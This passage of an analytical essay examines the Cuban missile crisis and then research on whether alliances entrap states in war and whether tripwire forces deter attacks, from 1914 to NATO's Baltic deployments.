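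Khrushchev had publicly demanded that trade the same morning, though a private letter the night before had seemed to offer withdrawal in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Bundy warned that a trade would look to NATO as if the United States were selling out an ally for its own safety. Kennedy replied that the alliance would also suffer if he refused and then had to go to war. He said most people would think the trade fair, and if the record showed that he could have had it, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

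Llewellyn Thompson, the adviser who knew Khrushchev best, thought the Soviet leader might settle for being able to say he had saved Cuba. Kennedy doubted it but agreed to answer the first letter and leave Turkey out of the reply. He then told a few advisers that he would also secretly promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months. His brother Robert, the attorney general, took the promise to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and stressed that the United States needed an answer within a day.

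Secrecy let Kennedy make the concession without public political damage. He refused to put the trade in writing, according to a National Security Archive text republished by Portside (2022). The National Security Archive found that Air Force leaders did not know about the deal when the Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963. Kennedy told former president Harry Truman of the trade, "We rejected that." Johnson never learned about the deal either. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have negotiated more seriously over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy had compromised. Nobody can answer that, but for about 25 years the public record suggested that firmness alone had succeeded.

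Kennedy may have had one more option ready. In 1987 Dean Rusk, the former secretary of state, said Kennedy had asked him to prepare a statement proposing the missile trade and leave it with Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official. Cordier would have passed it to U Thant on a signal from Washington, so that Kennedy could accept a request from the United Nations instead of a demand from Moscow. The story depends on Rusk's memory 25 years later, but it fits Kennedy's concern on the recordings about how a refusal would look.

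Accounts differ on what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. James Blight, who edited the transcript, concludes that Kennedy might have tightened the quarantine or made the trade but "would not go to war." Morgan thinks Kennedy intended to order air strikes and an invasion on 29 or 30 October. On the evening of 27 October he called up 24 air reserve squadrons, which the invasion plan required, but the recordings also show him postponing almost every use of force his advisers proposed.

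### Khrushchev's matching steps

Khrushchev also held back. He ordered home the ships that were still carrying longer-range missiles when the quarantine began. He had banned attacks on U-2s. Pliyev at first had the authority to use the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, but Moscow then reserved it for itself. In his private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev compared the two leaders to men pulling on a knotted rope, who might tighten the knot until neither could untie it.

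The next day, however, Khrushchev demanded more, and he did so over the radio, which made it harder for either side to back down. ExComm guessed that hard-liners had overruled him. Scholars now agree that Khrushchev wrote both letters. Between the letters, he had read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposing the missile trade and decided he could get more.

The U-2 shootdown then made Khrushchev more anxious to end the crisis, as did a letter from Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urging him to launch a full nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on Moscow radio on 28 October. According to a participant's account in Time, he used the radio because he feared war would break out during the six hours it took to encode and send a diplomatic message.

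### Did *The Guns of August* influence Kennedy?

Barbara Tuchman's book came out early in 1962, and many accounts credit it with making Kennedy cautious. The main source for this claim is *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. In it, the president has recently read Tuchman and says he does not want anyone to write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*. Robert Kennedy drafted the memoir to help his own presidential campaign, and the president's speechwriter edited it heavily after Robert's death. The History News Network even calls the memoir's account of the ExComm meetings "largely fictional" in light of the recordings.

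The remark about Tuchman was private, so the recordings cannot disprove it. But nobody mentions her or 1914 in Bundy and Blight's transcript of the most dangerous day. Other associates remembered Kennedy recommending the book, so he probably did read it, but it is much less certain that it changed any of his decisions. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, he already distrusted confident advice from the CIA and, to a lesser extent, the military. If the book did make him more careful, it did so with an account that historians have since largely rejected, in which leaders in 1914 lost control of events to railway timetables.

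### Events outside either leader's control

Some of the worst dangers did not depend on what Kennedy or Khrushchev chose. On 27 October another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to help it while Soviet fighters tried to intercept it. During the crisis, the United States also test-launched a long-range missile from California, which Soviet observers could have mistaken for an attack. Bernstein criticizes ExComm for hardly considering that subordinates might make a catastrophic mistake.

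The Americans also knew less than they thought about the options they were saving for later. The Soviet Union had sent 104 warheads for short-range weapons, and American policymakers did not learn of them until 1992. Soviet crews had placed three nuclear-armed cruise missiles within range of the American base at Guantánamo. Morgan thinks an invasion would probably have led to nuclear use, perhaps by local officers acting on their own. Keeping an invasion in reserve was therefore worth much less than ExComm believed.

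B-59 was one of four submarines that the Soviet Union had sent toward Cuba, each with a single nuclear torpedo. The U.S. Navy hunted them and dropped small practice charges to signal them to surface. McNamara had ordered a signaling procedure to prevent misunderstandings, and Washington passed it to Moscow, but there is no evidence that it reached the submarine captains. The temperature aboard B-59 rose above 120 degrees Fahrenheit, and men were fainting.

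Accounts of what happened on 27 October differ. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser retells the version of crew member Vadim Orlov, in which Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach his superiors and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted two other officers, including the flotilla's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, and decided to surface. When Orlov's story became public in 2002, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

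Arkhipov had said the danger came later, after the submarine surfaced. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997) describes searchlights, planes 20 to 30 meters overhead and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. In Morgan's reconstruction, Savitsky thought he was under attack and shouted that he was going below to launch the torpedo. An officer carrying signaling equipment briefly blocked the ladder, giving Arkhipov time to persuade Savitsky that the Americans were only signaling.

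Morgan concludes that B-59 was not quite as close to firing as people used to think. The National Security Archive itself calls Orlov's account of the torpedo order controversial. Both witnesses were recalling events from 35 or 40 years earlier. They disagree about whether the submarine was still under water, but agree that the captain considered using the torpedo and that other officers helped stop him. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about it at the time.

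### Did threats or flexibility move Khrushchev?

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the crisis, thought the president had settled too soon. With the thumbscrew on Khrushchev, he said, "we should have given it another turn every day," as The New York Review of Books quotes him. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 3,000, and its forces were visibly preparing to invade. Khrushchev sent his first, milder letter while Washington was applying pressure and before Kennedy had offered him anything on Turkey. Even in the secret meeting with Dobrynin, Robert Kennedy said his government was determined to get rid of the missile bases and would, in the extreme case, bomb them, according to the ambassador's cable, which Awesome Stories reproduces.

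This is good evidence that fear of an American attack brought Khrushchev to bargain, but not that he would have withdrawn without a trade for the Jupiters. McNamara reread the first letter on 27 October and found "twelve pages of—of fluff" with no promise to remove anything. Acheson's advice also assumes that each increase in pressure would have affected Khrushchev alone. On 27 October the next step would have been the strike on the anti-aircraft site. Thompson favored it that evening because it would kill some Russians and show that the United States was serious. But the soldiers at that site had fired against Khrushchev's orders, and Soviet troops elsewhere on the island had nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about.

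## Statistics on alliances: do guarantees drag states into war?

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers worried about seeming to sell out Turkey and about being pulled into a wider war by the missiles there. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) treats these two fears, abandonment and entrapment, as a dilemma for every ally. Abandonment means that an ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment means being drawn by an alliance into a war one would otherwise have stayed out of. Backing an ally firmly makes a state less likely to lose it but may encourage the ally to take more risks, while keeping a distance can restrain the ally but may lead it to look for a better partner.

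Glenn Snyder observed that a firm, explicit commitment gives a state the most leverage over its adversary, while a weak, ambiguous one gives it the most leverage over its ally. The commitment that best deters the adversary therefore does the least to restrain the ally. He thought this dilemma was worse before 1914, when several roughly equal powers depended on each other, than in the Cold War, when neither superpower needed its allies to survive.

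### Chain-ganging in 1914

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that among roughly equal powers, no state can restrain a reckless ally by threatening to sit out a war, because the ally's defeat would cripple the state's own security. But he also thought that equal powers might leave each other to stop an aggressor, as they did in the 1930s, so his theory can't be used to predict which will happen. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to fix this by adding leaders' beliefs about warfare. (This is Jack Snyder, who also studied the general staffs of 1914.) If leaders expect quick conquests, they must help an ally at once or lose it, so they commit to it unconditionally, which is called chain-ganging. They can wait if they expect defenders to hold out.

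The standard example of a guarantee dragging a state into war is Germany's "blank cheque" to Austria-Hungary. On 5 July 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Germany would stand by Austria-Hungary even if a move against Serbia led to war with Russia. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this the next day. Germany promised its support before it knew what Austria-Hungary would demand, and went beyond what its treaty required.

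Zagare, in *After Sarajevo*, asks why Germany would hand control of part of its foreign policy to a weaker power, and answers with a game in which the players are unsure of each other's preferences. The historian G. J. Meyer, quoted in Roads to the Great War (2023), points to the Second Balkan War of 1913, when Germany failed to support Austria-Hungary. Germany did not want Vienna to doubt the alliance again. Christensen and Snyder add that Schlieffen's strategy made Germany more dependent on its ally. It left few German troops facing Russia, so Germany needed the Austro-Hungarian army intact.

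France tightened its alliance with Russia for similar reasons. It had given Russia little help in the Bosnian crisis of 1909, and Russia gave it little in the Moroccan crisis of 1911. French leaders then came to see war with Germany as almost inevitable, and they feared being abandoned by Russia more than being drawn into a Russian war. In November 1912, when Austria-Hungary mobilized part of its army, the French war minister, Alexandre Millerand, scolded the Russian military attaché for his government's weak response. Raymond Poincaré, the premier and soon to be president, told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. Some French officials even thought a war over the Balkans desirable, because Russia would then be sure to fight.

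Russia's behavior is the best evidence for the theory. In 1910 its general staff expected Germany to send its main attack east, but resisted a closer commitment to France. A few years later it expected Germany to attack France first, and committed itself more firmly because it feared France would collapse within weeks and leave Russia to fight alone. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its supply trains were ready and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

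Britain could wait because the Channel protected it, and it planned to send only about four divisions at first. In 1839 it had joined the other great powers in promising to respect and protect Belgian neutrality. On 29 July 1914 the cabinet decided that acting on this promise would be a matter of policy, not legal obligation. On 2 August it agreed that a substantial violation of Belgian neutrality would compel Britain to act. Belgium had provoked nobody, so Britain was not entrapped by a reckless ally. The guarantee helped to unite a divided cabinet, but Grey also wanted to prevent a French defeat. The guarantee failed to deter Germany because the only current German war plan sent the army through Belgium.

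Grey faced the dilemma Glenn Snyder describes. He wanted to restrain France and Russia without alienating them, and to deter Germany without provoking it. A deliberately mixed message might have achieved all four aims, but each government could also interpret it as it hoped. Albertini thought a clear stance either way could have averted the war, but A. J. P. Taylor disagreed. Grey eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect its decisions.

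### Was anyone dragged into the war?

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, rejects both the logic of chain-ganging and its main example. The theory requires one ally, the hawk, that wants war and another, the dove, that wants peace but cannot let the hawk be defeated. The hawk knows this and acts recklessly, and the dove "reluctantly follows the hawk over the cliff's edge" (Tierney, quoted by the student essay site E-International Relations).

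Germany is a poor example of a peaceful state dragged into war by an ally. It urged Austria-Hungary to attack in July 1914, though it had restrained it under the same alliance eighteen months earlier. If Copeland is right about what German leaders wanted, the alliance didn't drag them into war, and even on Trachtenberg's milder reading they chose to run the risk. France also showed little reluctance in 1912.

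In their reply, *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Jack Snyder wrote that they had never tried to explain why wars start, only why they spread across the continent. This narrower claim is easier to defend. Russia's fear for France explains its hasty offensive. But France would have been at war even without its alliance commitments if Germany had followed its plan and attacked in the west first. The alliances and the war plans had shaped each other for twenty years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the war's spread.

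Glenn Snyder returned to the subject in 1997 and concluded that for the great powers of 1914, "losing allies was the worst case; war was only second worst." A government with that ranking can be entrapped without anyone losing control, because it accepts a war it does not want when it thinks losing its ally would be worse.

### Do allied states get into more disputes?

Researchers test whether alliances generally lead to war by comparing many pairs of states over many years. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, Leeds (2003) studied the years 1816 to 1944. For each pair of a possible challenger and a possible target in each year, Leeds examined whether the challenger started a militarized dispute by threatening, displaying or using force. Earlier studies had often treated all alliances alike and found no consistent effect. Leeds separated alliances by what each treaty obliged its members to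 do.

A challenger was less likely to start a dispute if the target had an ally committed to defend it. A challenger was more likely to start one if it had an ally committed to join an attack, or a promise from outsiders to stay neutral. Leeds's explanation is that a challenger learns from the treaties who will probably intervene. If so, pooling defensive and offensive pacts could easily hide both effects.

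Leeds and Jesse Johnson later extended the work on defense pacts to countries worldwide from 1816 to 2001. According to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a report on their research, countries with such pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second result bears on entrapment, because states emboldened by a guarantee should start more disputes. But a few allies can be reckless even if most are cautious, and one reckless ally may be enough to start a large war.

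In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers compared states before and after they formed alliances and argued the opposite, that defensive alliances provoke conflict. Leeds and Johnson defended their own result. The political scientist James Morrow then reanalyzed the data from both studies in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, using a formal model to decide which cases could distinguish deterrence from provocation. Both studies had included cases that could not. Among the cases that could, Morrow found suggestive evidence that alliances provoke only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. One possible reason is that an old rival learns little about its opponents' hostility from an alliance against it, while a state with no such history may see the alliance as the start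 of a threat.

### American disputes since 1948

The United States is a useful test because it has promised to defend more than 60 countries. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948 to see how far formal alliance commitments had driven American involvement. Over 65 years he found only five possible cases of entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. None was clear-cut, because in each case the United States had other reasons to get involved, allies also restrained it, or it limited its support.

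Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating. In another seven, the United States broke a security commitment or stopped an ally from attacking someone else. American leaders persuaded reluctant allies to join wars more often than allies dragged the United States into them.

The Vietnam War, in which about 58,000 Americans died, has the same weight in the count as a crisis in which none died. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, called Vietnam "a pretty big exception." Beckley has some reason to be cautious about the case, because South Vietnam never joined the alliance that American presidents cited, and only a protocol to the treaty covered it.

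The coding rule may also miss a slower kind of influence. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney et al., 2021) describes the worry that such relationships lead the United States to adopt its partners' interests as its own. If that happens and war follows, a researcher will find that American and allied interests matched and will not count the war as entanglement.

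Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) treats entrapment as a narrow form of entanglement. A state is entangled when an alliance obliges it to fight when it would rather not. It is entrapped only if its ally causes this by adopting a risky or offensive policy that the agreement did not cover. Kim argues that entrapment is rare because governments foresee it and write their treaties to prevent it. He bases this on treaty design and historical cases, so the paper gives no rate to compare with Leeds's results. Kim's later book, *The Supply Side of Security*, treats alliances as contracts whose terms depend partly on how many countries can offer protection, so a protector with few competitors can insist on more ways out.

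*How to entrap your protector* offers the Crimean War as a counterexample. In 1853 Russia demanded what amounted to a protectorate over the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans could not resist alone, and Britain did not at first intend to fight for them. They made a stand they expected to lose, which forced Britain to choose between intervening and letting Russia win. Britain intervened in January 1854, two months before it signed an alliance. About 750,000 people died in battle. In the paper, a case counts as entrapment if the protector would not have fought without the weaker state's efforts to draw it in, and judging that requires detailed knowledge of what both governments wanted. A dataset of formal treaties would also miss the case, because Britain committed itself before there was a treaty.

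### How treaties limit the risk

The simplest way for a state to protect itself from being dragged into an ally's war is to promise help only if the ally is attacked. The United States signed a defense treaty with South Korea in October 1953, when South Korea's president still hoped to reunify the country by force. The U.S. Senate approved it in January 1954 on the understanding that it applied only to an external armed attack. Treaties can also limit the territory they cover. In autumn 2020 Russia declined to help Armenia against Azerbaijan because the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh, outside the territory its treaty protected.

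Other treaties leave the response open. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, each member takes "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force" (quoted in Rubin 2026, *High, Dry and Allied*). The 1951 treaty between the United States, Australia and New Zealand requires them to consult when one feels threatened, and to meet an attack according to their own constitutional processes. Consultation gives a cautious ally a chance to object before it has to fight.

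These terms look different to the state that needs protection. Rubin notes that Donald Trump has increased European fears of abandonment by suggesting that the United States might not defend allies that spend little on defense. South Korea has to worry about both dangers at once. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) examines this problem through the American nuclear crises with North Korea. Doubts can also weaken the alliance itself. Leppo's survey of South Koreans, in *Crafting Commitment*, found that an unreliable partner reduced trust in the agreement and made people want less military integration.

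A government can also refuse to say whether it would fight, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Suppose the adversary and the protected state both think the protector will fight with probability *q*. The adversary gains 1 by taking territory unopposed and loses 3 if the protector fights. The protected state gains 1 by provoking the adversary if the protector backs it, and loses 4 if it is left alone. The expected results are:

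- adversary attacks: (1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 1 − 4*q*
- protected state provokes: *q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 4

The adversary holds back if *q* is above 25 percent, and the protected state holds back if *q* is below 80 percent, so any value in between restrains both. But suppose the territory is worth 9 to the adversary and the protected state loses only 1.5 if it is left alone. The adversary then holds back only if *q* is above 75 percent and the protected state only if it is below 60 percent, so no value restrains both. Ambiguity can also fail if the adversary's estimate of *q* is lower than the protected state's. Making the guarantee conditional on who started the fighting would solve the problem, because *q* would be high after an unprovoked attack and low otherwise. This works only if everyone can tell who attacked, and in July 1914 each side worked hard to make the other look like the attacker.

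American policy toward Taiwan has used both methods. The defense treaty of 1954 named only Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and Chiang Kai-shek's government agreed in accompanying letters not to use force without American consent, except in emergency self-defense. The treaty therefore did not clearly cover Quemoy, although Chiang's troops there might have forced the United States to help him anyway. The United States ended the treaty in 1980, after recognizing the government in Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supply defensive weapons and to keep the capacity to resist coercion of Taiwan, but it does not promise to fight. This is meant to leave both governments unsure whether the United States would fight, so that Beijing does not attack and Taipei does not declare independence. Joe Biden said several times as president that the United States would defend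 Taiwan, and each time his officials said that policy had not changed.

Glenn Snyder argues that such vagueness helps restrain the ally. *How to entrap your protector* suggests that it can have the opposite effect. A treaty shows where a protector's obligation ends, whereas an informal protector can expand its support step by step without noticing that it has passed the point where it meant to stop. Entrapment should work best when the commitment is informal and the protected state is too valuable to lose, and many American strategists would describe Taiwan that way. The Crimean case shows that this can happen, but not how often informal guarantees lead to entrapment.

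### What the counts leave out

Governments do not give guarantees at random, so the statistics can mislead in either direction. Suppose that 100 states face a 10 percent yearly risk of attack, that 900 face a 1 percent risk, and that a defense pact halves the risk. If 80 of the endangered states and 90 of the safer ones have pacts, we would expect about 4.5 attacks a year on the 170 states with pacts, a rate of 2.6 percent. We would expect about 10 on the other 830, a rate of 1.2 percent, so pacts would appear to roughly double the risk of attack even though they halve it.

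Pacts can also seem to prevent attacks if protectors avoid dangerous commitments. Suppose that pacts have no effect at all, and that 10 of the endangered states and 300 of the safer ones have them. The rate of attack is then 1.3 percent with a pact and 2.2 percent without one, so a useless pact seems to prevent about two-fifths of attacks. Researchers can adjust for measured differences such as military strength, distance and past disputes, but they have much more trouble adjusting for what a government privately expected when it signed. In some models that link the choice of allies to the outbreak of disputes, alliances show no effect in either direction.

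Beckley acknowledges a related limit. He studied only conflicts in which the United States took part, so he could not fully count the times an alliance kept it out of one. Successful deterrence is even harder to count because it leaves no dispute to record. If a guarantee deterred an attack every year for forty years, the data would show forty peaceful years, just as they would if nobody had wanted to attack the protected state.

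## Tests of tripwire forces: commitments that may have kept the peace

West Berlin is the most famous case of an expected attack that never came. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and during the Cold War the United States, Britain and France kept at most about 12,000 troops there, far too few to defend it. They were a tripwire force, stationed where an attacker would have to kill them, which should make a larger response likely. The purpose of such a force is extended deterrence, or deterring an attack on an ally by threatening to fight on the ally's behalf.

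### How a tripwire is supposed to work

In 1966 Schelling asked what 7,000 American soldiers in Berlin could do against the Red Army. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, quote his answer: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would put American pride and reputation at stake, and public demand for revenge would make it politically impossible for even a reluctant president to stay out. Soviet leaders could foresee this, so they would leave the city alone.

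A treaty might not have been convincing. Most alliance treaties contain loopholes, and France found a way out of its obligation to Czechoslovakia in 1938. A government has more trouble justifying staying out of a war once its own soldiers have died. Stationing troops also commits the government before a crisis makes staying out tempting, and leaves the attacker with the last chance to avoid a war. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that small forces can deter conventional wars as well as nuclear ones, and attributes this to nationalism, which it treats as a force in every country.

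### Why peace in Berlin proves little

Schelling thought the garrison could apparently "hold the entire Red Army at bay." Soviet and East German archives that opened later contain no sign that anyone was trying to get past it. Reiter and Poast report that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s intended to invade West Berlin. Communist leaders discussed the East German economy, refugees leaving for the West, diplomatic recognition and closing the access routes. In the summer of 1961, they debated how NATO would react if they closed the border, but not whether to take the city.

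Reiter and Poast conclude that the troops deterred no attack because nobody had planned one. This doesn't quite follow, because if a tripwire works well enough, nobody bothers to plan an attack, and the archives would contain no plans in either case. But the documents do show that Soviet leaders had other aims, which they could pursue without killing any Americans. Stalin blockaded the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, and Khrushchev let East Germany build the Wall.

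The same difficulty arises wherever peace follows a commitment. Suppose one historian thinks an enemy would have a 5 percent chance of attacking each year without troops present, and that the troops cut this to 1 percent. Another thinks the chance is 1 percent with or without them. Both would give forty years of peace a probability of 67 percent, so that peace cannot settle their argument. It does count against anyone who thinks the danger was 5 percent a year and the troops were useless, since forty peaceful years would then have had a probability of only 13 percent. Seeing what happened when the troops left would help show whether they mattered.

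### Korea with and without American troops

American combat troops left South Korea in 1949, and Soviet records show how this affected Stalin's decisions. That March, Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked him to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. Stalin refused, partly because the Americans would "interfere in case of hostilities." In September Moscow asked whether any Americans remained, and North Korea estimated 500 to 2,400.

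Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim promised victory within days. He wanted the war over before the Americans had "time to come to their senses." North Korea attacked on 25 June. The United States sent troops within days, and more than 36,000 Americans died in the three years of fighting.

This is the best evidence that committing too little can cause a war. The United States turned out to be willing to fight for South Korea, but by 1950 it had few forces or commitments there that would lead Stalin to expect this. If he had still faced 20,000 American troops, he would probably have refused again to support an invasion. Keeping them there would have left Washington somewhat less free to stay out of a war, but it chose to fight anyway when the war came.

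In January 1950, Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, gave a speech describing an American defense perimeter that excluded South Korea. Many accounts blame the speech for the Korean War, but Acheson also indicated that the United Nations would resist aggression elsewhere in the Pacific. Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a "smokescreen," according to documents that Reiter and Poast cite. Stalin kept worrying about American intervention for months afterwards, so he probably did not take the speech as a promise to stay out.

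More than the withdrawal changed between Stalin's refusal and his approval. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists won the Chinese civil war that autumn. Stalin also thought a war in Korea would help him stop China from competing for leadership of the communist world.

American troops stayed in South Korea after the armistice of 1953, and about 28,000 were still there in 2021. North Korea has not invaded again, but the United States also signed a defense treaty with South Korea, which built a far stronger army than it had in 1950. The long peace is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of American troops than Stalin's questions about troop numbers are.

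### Can a small force stop a quick seizure?

Reiter and Poast think the size of the American force mattered to Stalin more than the prospect of American deaths. Twenty thousand soldiers could have slowed an invasion until help came, which a few hundred could not have done. An attacker may hope for a fait accompli, overrunning a territory within days and digging in before reinforcements arrive. Driving it out would then take so much fighting that the defender might give up, even if its own soldiers had died.

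Suppose an attacker gains 1 if nobody fights back, gains 0.5 if it holds the territory through a war, and loses 2 if a war drives it out. If it has a 20 percent chance of holding on, it expects to lose 1.5 from a war, so it will not attack once the chance of a response exceeds 40 percent, which a tripwire might achieve. But if it has a 90 percent chance of holding on, it expects to gain 0.25 from a war, so it will attack even if a response is certain. Only a force large enough to reduce its chance of holding on can deter it.

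Reiter and Poast see the German generals of 1914 as attackers of this kind. Moltke assumed that Britain would enter the war but that its troops would arrive too late to save Belgium. In 1913 the Belgian chief of staff estimated that defending Liège would take 60,000 men, but only 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked. Schlieffen wrote in 1912 that the march through Belgium would be "very difficult" if the English army was present. Reiter and Poast conclude that a substantial British force in Belgium before the crisis might have prevented the war, but that a token force would have changed nothing.

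There is strong evidence that a large garrison would have upset the German plan, which depended on taking Liège within days. It is less clear that a small one would have been useless. Reiter and Poast rely on the generals' views and set aside those of German civilians. But on 1 August the Kaiser halted the advance in the west because of a telegram suggesting that Britain would keep France neutral. He might also have hesitated if invading Belgium had been certain to kill British soldiers on the first day. Either garrison would have been hard to arrange, since Belgium was neutral.

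The Korean case is also inconclusive. When Stalin said American troops would "interfere", he could have meant that they were strong or that fighting them would bring a larger war. American officials privately called the force that remained in 1950 a tripwire, but it consisted largely of military advisers, and Washington had not announced that their deaths would lead to war. So Stalin's approval of the invasion reveals little about whether a tripwire deters an attacker who understands it.

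### Would voters demand revenge?

Schelling's argument depends on how the public would react. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward began to test this in an experiment described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people online and showed them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Musgrave and Ward varied fifteen features of the scenarios at random so they could estimate each one's separate effect on support for American intervention.

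| Feature of the scenario | Approximate change in support |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the country, compared with none | +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of American troops, compared with none | +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | +5 points |
| Approval by the United Nations Security Council | +5 points |
| Even odds of success, compared with near certainty | −6 points |
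| Probable failure, compared with near certainty of success | −15 points |
| Several thousand American casualties, compared with several hundred | −8 points |
| More than 10,000 American casualties, compared with several hundred | −17 points |

The number of troops in the country made no visible difference, while the war's prospects and costs mattered much more. This supports Reiter and Poast's point about quick seizures, because an attacker who makes a counterattack look hopeless also makes it unpopular.

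Nobody had attacked the American troops in those scenarios. Musgrave and Ward's *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports two experiments that included such attacks. The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and the answers suggested that respondents were motivated more by revenge than by concern about reputation.

Leaders can also inflame or calm the public's anger. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losses in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. These cases show that soldiers' deaths do not automatically lead to war, although none of them involved the invasion of an ally. Michael Tomz, another political scientist, ran an experiment in which a president threatened to push out an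 invader and then did nothing. People disapproved of the president more if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting.

The surveys weaken Schelling's claim that there would be "no graceful way out." They do not show that tripwires fail to deter, because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects Americans to do. A Soviet leader who overestimated Americans' desire for revenge would still have held back.

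### Comparisons across many countries

Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) compared 58 crises between 1885 and 1984 in which a state tried to protect another from a threatened attack. Deterrence succeeded in more than half of them. It was more likely to succeed if the defender could deny the challenger a quick and decisive victory, and if it matched the challenger's moves without giving way or going much further. Defenders that had backed down or refused to compromise in an earlier confrontation with the same challenger were more likely to fail.

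Huth's result on quick victories agrees with Reiter and Poast's. But his study included only crises in which someone had already threatened an attack, so he could not count the challengers whom a visible garrison had discouraged from making threats.

In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser studied longer-term deterrence from 1950 to 2000. They found that states formally allied with a nuclear power were less likely to face violent disputes, but that stationing that power's nuclear weapons on the ally's territory gave no further protection. One possible reason is that governments often kept such deployments secret, so the weapons added little to the alliance's public commitment.

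*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) uses data since the Second World War to compare American forces on an ally's territory with forces nearby. Deterrence failed less often when a larger share of American strength was on the ally's soil, and more often when a larger share was nearby. Nearby forces can intervene but can also leave, so an opponent learns less from them about American intentions. The result supports stationing troops in the country to be protected, but it does not show whether they deter by drawing the United States into a war if attacked or by helping to defend the country.

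### What allies think of small forces

Tripwires are also supposed to convince the ally that help will come. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Rethinking Reassurance*, argue that token forces reassure allies less than capable ones do. An ally may doubt the United States' ability to defeat Russia as well as its willingness to try, and a president can withdraw a small force in a crisis. Former senior officials from the Baltic states told them that American "skin in the game" increased their confidence, but so did advanced weapons, particularly ones that could counter Russian airpower. A former Estonian undersecretary of defense said that such weapons made tripwire forces more effective.

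Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg consider a permanent base the best signal, but politically difficult. They recommend armed drones and missile-carrying ships, which a president would be less afraid to leave in place because fewer Americans would be at risk. That advice gives up what made Schelling's garrison a commitment, because losing a drone would not force the United States to retaliate the way losing soldiers would. It also relies partly on offshore forces, which Gartzke and Kagotani found to be worse at deterring attacks.

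Citizens may want something different from officials or strategists. In *Credibility in crises*, Sukin and Lanoszka (2024) surveyed people in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania in March 2022, just after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Respondents favored the United States reassuring them through economic sanctions and public statements of support, partly because these carried less risk of escalation. Their answers are evidence about what reassures people in these countries, and Russia may judge the same measures differently.

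### NATO's move to larger forces

In 2016 NATO agreed to place multinational battlegroups of about 1,200 troops in each of the Baltic states and Poland. In a war game published that year by the American think tank RAND, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. The battlegroups were therefore close to pure tripwires. At the Madrid summit in June 2022, the allies promised "additional robust in-place combat-ready forces," according to the Atlantic Council's *European allies can boost NATO unity at the Ankara summit*. They planned to be able to expand the battlegroups to brigades of 3,000 to 5,000 troops.

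Progress on the Madrid commitments has been slow. The Washington research institute CSIS (2023) found that governments had carried them out unevenly. In 2026 the Atlantic Council was still urging European allies to station full-strength combat brigades in each Baltic state.

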